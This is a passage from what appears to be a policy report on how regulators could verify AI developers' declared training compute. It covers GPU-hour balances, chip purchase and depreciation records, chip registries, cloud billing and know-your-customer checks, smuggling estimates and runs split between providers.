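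Honest errors should be positive in some years and negative in others. In the ten years to 1992, the British figures in Hansard (1994) included six apparent gains and four apparent losses, ranging from a loss of 11.5 kg to a gain of 9.8 kg. A hidden training run can only increase the unexplained balance. A regulator should therefore keep a running total over several years, because a company with 1% left over every year is more suspicious than one whose balance is 3% in one year and minus 2% in the next.

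Comparing the sender's figures with the receiver's has revealed losses of nuclear material. At Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, a broken pipe spilled dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell. Several safety instruments were malfunctioning, and Lyman credits the plant's accounting staff with first noticing, in March 2005, that the plutonium measured on arrival didn't match the amount sent. By then the leak was eight months old. An AI company could finish several training runs in that time, so an annual balance would probably reveal a hidden run only after the model existed.

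Explanations that arrive late are also hard to check. In January 2003, Japan admitted a cumulative difference of 206 kg at its Tokai reprocessing plant, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later it cut the figure to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to leftover metal casings. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. A developer could similarly attribute a gap in its compute balance to idle time and small experiments, since these are plausible and the developer supplies the estimates.

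A regulator can count chips, which have serial numbers, far more exactly than nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium stuck inside a pipe. But inspectors can measure plutonium again later if it hasn't gone missing. When they doubted an explanation for a 69 kg discrepancy at a Japanese fuel factory, the operator eventually shut the plant down, cleaned out the equipment and reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, at a cost of $100 million. Nobody can recount last year's GPU-hours, so the regulator depends on whatever logs and meter readings the developer and its suppliers kept at the time.

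The dispute over the fuel factory dragged on until a campaign group made it public in 1994, and Lyman complains that other differences went unresolved for years or decades. A compute regulator would need a deadline for resolving differences and a list of steps to take when it expires. In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or project in question, then demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases it could have some clusters switched off while it investigates.

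### Compute accounting

Researchers on AI treaties call this kind of balance compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator of a data centre must add up its declared and verified uses, compare the total with the most its chips could have done, and argue that too little remains for a violation. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting as comparing sources and uses of compute, which ideally match completely. They note that earlier writers used the term more narrowly, for estimating how much compute a cloud customer consumed.

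Both definitions require someone to verify the declared uses, which a balance drawn up from records does not. In the worked example, the 780 million declared hours are the developer's own figure, which nobody verified.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that verified use doesn't show how much work the chips did. The backward pass of training needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so chips often discard some and calculate them again. A developer might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP for which its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. This recomputation is normal, but a developer could claim it without doing it and use the time for something else. On a declared run of 10^26 FLOP, the same ratio would leave 5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for up to five runs at the European threshold.

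Baker and colleagues set out three ways to close this gap. In one, they assume that the developer ran its declared work efficiently and allow it only the hours an efficient run would need. Suppose a developer says a run of 10^26 FLOP took 100 million H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of 28%. They report that about 50% is already common in training. At that rate the run needs 56 million hours, and the developer has to explain the other 44 million, enough for six runs of 10^25 FLOP. An honest developer with slow software would fail this test, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier offer technical help.

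Another way is to estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power consumption and limit how many operations the developer may claim for each one the model needs. The strictest limit is one for one, which would amount to banning recomputation. Baker and colleagues say this would make training considerably less efficient. Converting power into operations is also difficult, because the energy per operation depends on the chip, the cooling and the type of work.

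The remaining method is to compare each chip's power use or network traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. This could detect false labels as well as missing hours. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the electric current of a single chip to detect nearly all of the training hidden among other declared work.

The method that assumes the chips run efficiently is the closest to an audit of records, because chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, according to Baker and colleagues. The two methods that rely on power or traffic patterns need sensors in the data centre.

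In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a version that cloud companies could introduce within about a year. Each company would use its billing and allocation records to calculate the FLOP it supplied to each customer, check the total against the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. If the company couldn't measure a customer's utilisation, it would assume a standard figure. If it assumed 40% and the real figure was 60%, it would understate the customer's compute by a third. The company would also be checking its reports against its own bills, so a regulator would still want to compare those bills with the number of chips the company has. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's likely effectiveness as medium, and suggest that providers share information to catch customers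 that split their work between providers.

### Capacity and use

Purchase and billing records put an upper limit on how much computing a developer had available, but they don't show what it used the computing for. An invoice for a million H100-hours looks the same whether the customer trained a model or ran a chatbot.

A company could therefore make the totals match by overstating its idle time and experiments. The company in the example could report 80 million idle hours instead of 70 million, and 146 million hours of experiments instead of 130 million. That would eliminate its 26 million unexplained hours, and it would not need to falsify any purchase records or invoices.

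According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to check that the declared uses are true, that known clusters did nothing else, and that there are no unknown clusters. They argue that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught. Chip sales records and supplier confirmations are good evidence on unknown clusters, and balancing available against declared GPU-hours tests whether known clusters did anything else. Neither tests whether the declared uses are true, so a regulator that relied on records alone should expect false declarations of use.

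Technical monitoring has the opposite limitation, because it doesn't find undeclared data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work matches the traffic. The proposal explicitly excludes undeclared clusters. A regulator would need chip records to find the data centres and a system like this to learn what happened inside them.

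Another check on declared work is to repeat a small part of it. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the developer hands over its code, data and saved copies of the model, and a data centre that both sides trust reruns short segments of the training. If the results match, the developer did the work it claimed. The method requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it needs one to five years of development.

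Idle time may be easier to verify if it falls on the same chips all year. The IAEA puts stored nuclear material in tamper-evident containers or under cameras, so that inspectors can rely on an old count if nobody has opened the container, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The 70 million idle hours in the example equal 8,000 chips switched off for the whole year. If the developer left the same 8,000 chips unused, it could unplug them and let the regulator seal the racks. But if every chip is idle for about two hours a day, while jobs load or wait for repairs, the regulator cannot seal the racks and has to rely on logs and electricity readings.

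Restricting the connections between chips removes the need to find out what the chips did. Large training runs must pass huge amounts of data among thousands of chips, while a group of about a hundred can answer users' requests almost independently. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, connected by links too slow for training. A regulator that had inspected the links could then exclude those chips' hours from the balance, whatever use the developer declared.

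For small companies, records of capacity can be enough. A company with 500 H100-equivalents has 4.4 million GPU-hours available in a year. Even at 60% utilisation, the top of the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models, that is less than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator doesn't need to know what the chips did, as long as the company has no other chips and did not pool its own with someone else's. Scher and Thiergart expect pooling to become easier as developers get better at training one model across several data centres.

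## Chips a company owns: purchase records, asset registers and depreciation

The GPU-hour balance depends on an accurate count of the developer's chips. A regulator can use purchase records to count the chips the developer owns, and outside companies and public bodies also hold many of these records. The developer's accounts provide a rougher check, because the cost of the chips reduces its reported profits for years after it buys them.

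### The records of one purchase

Suppose a developer buys 50,000 chips for $2 billion, in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. It sends the seller an order, and the seller ships the servers with a list of serial numbers and an invoice. If the servers cross a border, the developer or its customs broker files a customs entry. Staff at the data centre check the delivery and write a receiving report. The accounts department adds the servers to the asset register, the company's list of the equipment it owns, and starts charging depreciation, which spreads the cost over the years of use. When the company later sells or scraps the servers, it takes them off the register.

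| Record | What it shows | Who outside the company holds a copy or a matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Model, quantity, price and delivery address | The seller, and often a lender that finances the purchase |
| Supplier invoice | Quantity shipped and amount due | The seller. The developer's bank has a record of the payment |
| Customs entry | Importer, value, origin and product code | The customs authority, the broker and the carrier |
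| Receiving report | Date and number of servers that arrived | The carrier has a signed delivery receipt, and a landlord may log the delivery |
| Serial numbers | The identity of each server, and often of each chip | The server maker and the chip maker, which need them for warranty claims |
| Asset register | Cost, location and date of first use | Usually nobody has a full copy, but auditors, insurers, lenders and tax offices may have extracts |
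| Depreciation schedule | The cost charged each year | The auditor. The tax authority has a version that often follows different rules |
| Disposal record | Date and destination | The buyer or recycler |

The developer's own staff write the receiving report and the register, so a regulator should trace serial numbers from the seller's shipping list to the register and the racks. If the racks hold a chip that no known seller shipped to the developer, the developer may have bought it second-hand or borrowed it from an affiliate.

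The server maker is often a better company to ask about a developer's chip purchases than the chip maker. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. It uses purchase orders, product specifications and other sources to estimate sales to the customers who buy this way, according to a passage of its 2026 annual filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Its figure for one developer may therefore be an estimate, while the server maker can list the actual deliveries.

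Customs entries identify the importer and the value of the goods, but their product codes are broad. Most international trade data stop at a six-digit code, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that AI and non-AI products share codes at that level. A World Trade Organization list of AI-related goods has roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to servers. A regulator looking for one developer's chips needs the individual entries and the invoices behind them, because the published totals would not reveal a missing batch.

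### Estimating a chip count from depreciation

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount in each year of an asset's useful life, the period over which the company expects to use it. If the chips will be worth nothing at the end, then:

yearly charge = number of chips × cost per chip ÷ useful life in years

The 50,000 chips cost $40,000 each, so over five years the company charges $400 million a year. An outsider who knows only the charge can rearrange the formula:

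number of chips = yearly charge × useful life ÷ cost per chip

But $400 million a year in depreciation also fits 60,000 chips written off over six years. The extra 10,000 chips could supply 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 12 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The cost per chip is just as uncertain. Epoch AI assumes $30,000 to $40,000 or more for the chips that CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, was buying in 2025. It puts Nvidia's large racks at under $50,000 a chip, including networking. Across those prices, a charge of $400 million fits anything from 24,000 to 80,000 chips:

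| Cost per chip | Written off over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 40,000 chips | 66,700 | 80,000 |
| $40,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| $50,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 | 48,000 |

Published accounts rarely narrow the range of possible chip counts much, since companies tend to report one total for all their servers and network equipment. With the asset register, a regulator can count the chips directly and use depreciation to test whether the register is complete. Suppose the register lists 50,000 chips that cost $2 billion and have a five-year life, which gives a depreciation charge of $400 million a year. If the ledger shows $480 million, the extra $80 million a year implies another $400 million of equipment with the same life that isn't on the register. The test won't detect a purchase that the company left out of both the register and the depreciation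 charge, for example by recording the chips as a research expense in the year it bought them. The regulator would then have to find the payment to the seller.

Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so chips in storage add nothing to the charge. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, of which about 79,000 (15%) were waiting for power. It also estimates that the compute operating worldwide at that date was about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. A developer could run chips for months while its accounts list them as not yet in service, and delaying the depreciation would also increase its reported profits. The regulator can check the date of first use against the building's electricity readings.

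A change in useful life alters the annual charge even if the company keeps the same chips. After two years, the company in the example has written off $800 million and has $1.2 billion left. If it extends the life from five years to six, it spreads the remainder over four more years and charges $300 million a year. An outsider who applies the formula with a six-year life gets 45,000 chips, and one who assumes five years gets 37,500. Both would wrongly conclude that the company had disposed of some chips.

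### The dispute over how long AI chips last

Large technology companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, argues that AI chips last only one to three. He is mainly concerned with competition. He thinks slow depreciation makes AI services look cheaper to provide than they are, which helps large companies win customers before the true cost appears in their accounts. He assumes, for example, that Microsoft spends about $40 billion a year on AI computing hardware. Writing off one year's spending over six years adds about $6.5 billion to the yearly depreciation charge, compared with about $13 billion over three years.

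Kshirsagar gives two reasons to expect chips to have short useful lives. The first is physical wear from heat and electrical stress. The only evidence given for this is an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that chips running at 60% to 70% utilisation survive one to two years, or three at most, and Kshirsagar invites corrections. The second is that newer chips make old ones uncompetitive. Nvidia's GB200 answers users' requests four to five times faster than the H100, so a three-year-old chip may not be worth running even if it still works.

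Some evidence points to a longer life. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls the exact lifetime controversial but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Its model of CoreWeave's fleet assumes no retirements in 2026 because demand for older chips remains strong. The model also assumes that H100s rent for $2 an hour and are in use 80% of the time, which puts CoreWeave's estimated 2025 revenue close to the actual $5.1 billion. At that rate an H100 earns about $14,000 a year and uses about $1,000 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so an owner with spare power and space has good reason to keep it running.

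An owner short of power might still replace a chip early. By Epoch AI's figures, the newer B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for 1.4 times the power. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years.

An obsolete chip can still train a model, so a regulator needs to know when chips stop running, whereas investors care about when they stop being profitable. If chips do fail after two years, a developer's register will include thousands that no longer work, and a dishonest developer could report working chips as broken. The regulator should ask for evidence of each disposal, such as a warranty return, a sale invoice or a recycler's certificate with serial numbers.

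Chips that outlast their accounting life can run for years without adding to the depreciation charge. A developer that bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2020 and wrote them off over five years would have them on its books at zero in 2026. It could delete them from the register without changing its profits or net assets, so an auditor would have little reason to ask why. But they would still have the computing power of about 3,000 H100s and could supply 26 million H100-hours a year, enough for three runs of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator should compare each year's register with the previous year's and ask what happened to every chip that has disappeared.

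### Chips that a company designs itself

A company that designs its own chips may never buy a finished one. It can buy silicon wafers from a foundry and memory from memory companies, then pay a packaging company to assemble the parts. The foundry's invoice shows how many wafers it made but not how many working chips they yielded. For example, if each wafer has room for 60 chips and 60% to 80% of them work, 1,000 wafers yield between 36,000 and 48,000 working chips.

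Memory purchases can narrow the estimate of how many chips a company has made. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the company bought 300,000 stacks, it could have completed at most 37,500 chips. The framework in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and wafers they require, and a regulator could do the same calculation in reverse.

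Google's chips, called TPUs, are easier to trace because Broadcom helps design them and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received about 2 million of them, which is a little over $6,000 each. At $6,250 a chip, an annual depreciation charge of $400 million over five years would mean 320,000 chips. An outsider who assumed Nvidia's prices would estimate 50,000 and miss more than four-fifths of them.

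Until 2026, Google owned all of its TPUs and rented some to other companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then placed orders worth $21 billion to buy them directly. Epoch AI projects that Anthropic will own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. A regulator can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU, and has to ask Broadcom where it sent them.

### Estimates of who owns AI chips

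Without access to company records, outsiders have to estimate ownership from public sources. Epoch AI has the most detailed figures. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

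According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips, which make up most of the total, by dividing Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two main recent generations by October 2025.

Epoch AI next divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia reports that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI adjusts the analysts' figures until they agree with Nvidia's statements and the buyers' investment spending. For example, analysts estimated Meta's share at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's investment in a year when Meta was expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch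 AI raised the estimate to about 13%.

The figures for CoreWeave are more precise because the company published its chip count and power capacity when it prepared to go public. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. A separate check, which applies the ratio of computing to power at another large site, gives 734,000. Epoch AI treats the two estimates as consistent, but the second is below the interval, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

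Most of the estimates are much less certain. In Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound of an interval is typically about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's own chips, for which it relies on indirect evidence and a few analysts. Its interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference roughly equal to the combined holdings of CoreWeave and the developer xAI. The data omit chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI believes those companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. The data have also contained bookkeeping errors. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI made a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category.

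These figures also record who owns chips rather than who uses them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. When it was written, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute, so ownership data would be of almost no use for checking their declarations. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

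A regulator could still use the estimates to decide whom to question. If a company's declared inventory is far below the bottom of the published range, either the estimate or the inventory is wrong, and the seller can confirm which. The estimates are too imprecise to reveal a hidden training run, because even a 1% error on a million chips is 10,000 chips, which could be enough for one.

### Chips that official records put in the wrong place

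Smuggling can make sales records mislead a regulator about where chips are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls by selling to companies in other countries that send the chips on to China. The seller's records then name a buyer that no longer has the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total compute.

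Epoch AI reached the estimate by two routes, one of which starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Twelve cases from indictments and press investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one of those two, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. The prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, though other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half arrived.

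The other large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and closely resembles the tests a compute regulator would use. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Smuggling is alleged but not proven, since the missing 50,000 chips could also be in transit or storage. Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China.

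The estimate then has to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 known chips would imply a total of about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%. After its adjustments, Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000.

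The other route starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through these sellers. This gives a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two routes roughly agree, but their ranges are so wide that this only modestly supports the combined figure. The report compares its estimate with an earlier one by the newsletter ChinaTalk, which was 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

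These smuggling cases show that a seller can record a genuine sale to a genuine company and still be wrong about who has the chips. They don't show that developers in Europe or America hide chips in the same way. The smugglers had buyers who could not obtain the chips legally and were willing to pay up to twice the normal price. The problem is probably mainly with smaller buyers. In its ownership figures, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia is right about sales to CoreWeave, xAI and the largest cloud companies, and that most smuggled chips passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies. When a regulator confirms a sale to a small company, it should also ask for evidence that the company still has the chips.

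### Chip registries

A chip registry would record each advanced AI chip's unique identifier, owner and location, and update the record whenever the chip changed hands. Ansari describes a record that runs from manufacture to destruction, as in nuclear material accounting, and rates it as achievable in the near term without fundamental research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations.

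In the version they consider sufficient, inspectors track every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre, and transfers anywhere else are presumed forbidden. They think this is practical because few companies make the parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates AI chip packaging, and only three companies make the necessary memory.

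Commercial records already cover most of a chip's early life, but they are scattered among companies and usually stop at the first sale. A registry would add resales, moves between sites and scrapping, and would let a regulator search by chip as well as by company. At present, a regulator that wants to know who has the chips Megaspeed imported has to ask Megaspeed. With a registry, it could look up their identifiers and find either a later owner or a record that nobody had updated. The registry would also reveal chips owned by an affiliate that the developer never mentioned, provided the affiliate had registered them.

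The registry would still depend on people reporting moves honestly, so it would need physical checks. Ansari describes a method in which a chip answers coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The H100 already has cryptographic keys built in at manufacture that could help identify it. A 2024 analysis that Ansari cites estimates that a software version would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

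Chips sold before the registry opened would be harder to cover. Their owners would have to declare them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors would have to search for any left undeclared. They note that Epoch AI's data trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a named owner. (The total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, not physical chips.) China accounts for 1.12 million of the remainder, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold the other 3.36 million.

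Chips sold before the registry opened will make up a shrinking share of total computing power. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grew at that rate, the older chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But a small fraction of them would be enough to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 unregistered H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

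## Chips a company rents: cloud invoices and reserved-capacity contracts

A developer that rents its chips has no asset register for a regulator to check. The nearest equivalent is the cloud company's record of what each customer rents, which the company needs for billing.

### What a cloud company records

A bill for AI chips depends on the customer, the type and number of chips, and how long the customer rents them. The provider also knows how it connected the chips, which matters because a large training run needs fast links between thousands of them.

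Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use these records to check on AI developers. They studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers. They concluded that a provider could estimate how much computing a customer used, and probably recognise large-scale training, without reading the customer's code or data.

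| Record | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? | Use in testing a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it | Links an account to a developer |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible | GPU-hours available |
| Power use and network traffic in the cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed | Whether the chips were working |
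| How busy each chip and its memory were | Some do | As above | Utilisation |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Providers normally can't see it | Which model the customer trained |

In a cloud rental, the number of GPU-hours rented is the hardest thing to falsify and the customer's identity is among the easiest, so a provider can be nearly certain that someone rented five million GPU-hours and still be wrong about who it was.

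A provider has to assume a utilisation rate to convert billed hours into FLOP, unless it can measure utilisation using the counters inside each chip.

Telling training from other work is less certain. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI jobs by model type with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers mostly ran such test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

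The scheme works best when the provider is independent of the developer. Google trains its models on its own chips, so any invoices are internal. Heim and colleagues think companies like this, and close partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny in these cases, including whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

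### Hours held and hours used

Cloud companies sell the same chips on different terms, and the terms determine what an invoice proves. With on-demand rental, the customer pays from when it starts a machine until it switches the machine off, so the billed hours are close to the hours the machine was on, though its chips may have been idle. With reserved capacity, the customer usually pays for the whole term. A customer may also promise to spend a minimum amount over several years, whether or not it uses the service. Part of that money may be for chips that the provider hasn't installed yet, so a regulator needs to know when each batch became available.

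Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100s for a year, or 87.6 million GPU-hours, and declares 60 million. The other 27.6 million would be enough for four training runs of 10^25 FLOP each at 40% utilisation. The developer might have left the chips idle, resold the time or used it for undeclared work. The invoice would be the same in all three cases, so the regulator needs other records to find out which happened.

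| Explanation | Record that can test it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were idle | The provider's metered data on when each machine ran jobs and how busy its chips were | If the customer runs all its own software on the machines, the provider may not be able to read the chips' counters |
| The developer resold the time | The resale contract, payments from the buyer and the buyer's own confirmation | The buyer may be an affiliate |
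| The developer used the chips | Power and network readings for the developer's racks | They don't show what the work was for |

Metered use is the most direct test because it gives dates. The 27.6 million hours are equivalent to about 3,150 chips idle all year, or all 10,000 idle for 115 days. If the developer says that a third of the cluster was never switched on, or that the whole cluster was down from January to April, the provider can check the metering records for those machines or months.

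Power readings are a useful second source. The figure used earlier for a running H100, including its share of the server and cooling, was 1.4 kilowatts. At that rate, 27.6 million hours of work would need about 39 gigawatt-hours, and the declared hours would need about 84. If the racks used 120 gigawatt-hours, the chips can't have been idle for a third of the year. Heim and colleagues note that power rises considerably when a machine starts work but not in proportion to its speed, so the readings are better evidence of whether chips were working than of how much they computed.

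Resale is harder to check because the provider bills the developer and may never learn who used the chips. The regulator should look for the resold hours in the buyer's records. Otherwise the developer can subtract them from its balance without the buyer adding them to its own.

The leftover hours may also have been used for exempt experiments. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers refine it repeatedly. If the 60 million declared hours were all final runs, another 60 million to 180 million hours of development would be normal, so a surplus of only 27.6 million would be surprisingly small. The regulator might then ask whether the developer ran its experiments on another provider's chips.

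### Converting payments into hours

A regulator may see only the payments, for instance in bank statements, and have to estimate the hours from the price. Suppose a developer paid a cloud company $100 million last year and the usual price of an H100 is $2 an hour. The payment appears to have bought 50 million GPU-hours, but the true figure depends on the contract:

- **Discounts:** If the developer negotiated a price of $1.60, it got 62.5 million hours. A regulator that assumed $2 would miss 12.5 million, nearly enough for two runs of 10^25 FLOP.
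- **Prepayments:** If $30 million was for the following year, the developer bought only 35 million hours for this one. It could use the other 15 million next year without making any payment that would alert the regulator.
- **Bundled services:** If $20 million paid for storage, data transfer and technical support, the rest bought 40 million hours.
- **Mixed chip types:** If half the money went on older A100s at $1 an hour, the developer got 75 million GPU-hours, but these did the work of only about 40 million H100-hours.

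The errors in estimating compute from payments don't reliably cancel out. Discounts and earlier prepayments make the regulator's estimate too low, which is the dangerous error, while bundled services make it too high. A confirmation request to a cloud company should therefore cover hours by chip type and date as well as the amount billed. Payments are still useful for finding a provider that the developer didn't mention, unless the developer paid in credits or shares.

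### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. A provider would verify the customer's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether anyone was subletting it. The checks would apply above a compute threshold, and the provider could calculate each customer's usage from the chip-hours it already bills. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that crossed it without completing the checks.

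Egan and Heim expect the burden to be small. Most customers use either far less computing than a leading model needs or far more. A buyer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team that already knows the buyer's identity.

Banking also shows how such a rule can fail. Egan and Heim report that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and customers evaded the rules more. If cloud companies face no penalty for failing to report, a regulator can conclude little from the absence of a report.

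The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. According to *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. The American companies would also have had to report any transaction that they knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities.

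Even if it had taken full effect, the rule would not have produced independent figures for American developers. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required American developers to report their own training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to collect information on domestic customers too, so that the government could check those reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

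The United States has since turned to export controls to regulate who uses rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs those controls. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

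The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. The rule adds together capacity in data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites.

The rule gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out who ultimately controls their customers, and a compute regulator could use that information. But it covers only customers tied to the listed countries, and although it limits how much capacity they can access, it doesn't require anyone to report how many hours they used. It would help little in checking an American or European developer's declaration.

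### Runs split between providers

A cloud company sees only the hours it supplies. A developer could buy 3 million H100-hours from each of three providers and train one model with each provider in turn, transferring a saved copy of the model between them. At 40% utilisation, each provider would supply about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold, but the whole run would use 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

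Providers could compare their customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict this. They suggest that the authorities issue guidance, as they have already done to say that companies may share information about cyber threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by collecting reports from every provider and adding them up itself.

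Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a run among providers is difficult if the legal threshold is slightly above the largest existing models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This argument doesn't apply to the European threshold, which is well below the largest models. Splitting a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would take only five providers.

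Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch developers that split or disguise their training runs. Their method relies on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model.
- Those companies can record each job's chips, hours, network traffic and similar data without reading the customer's code.
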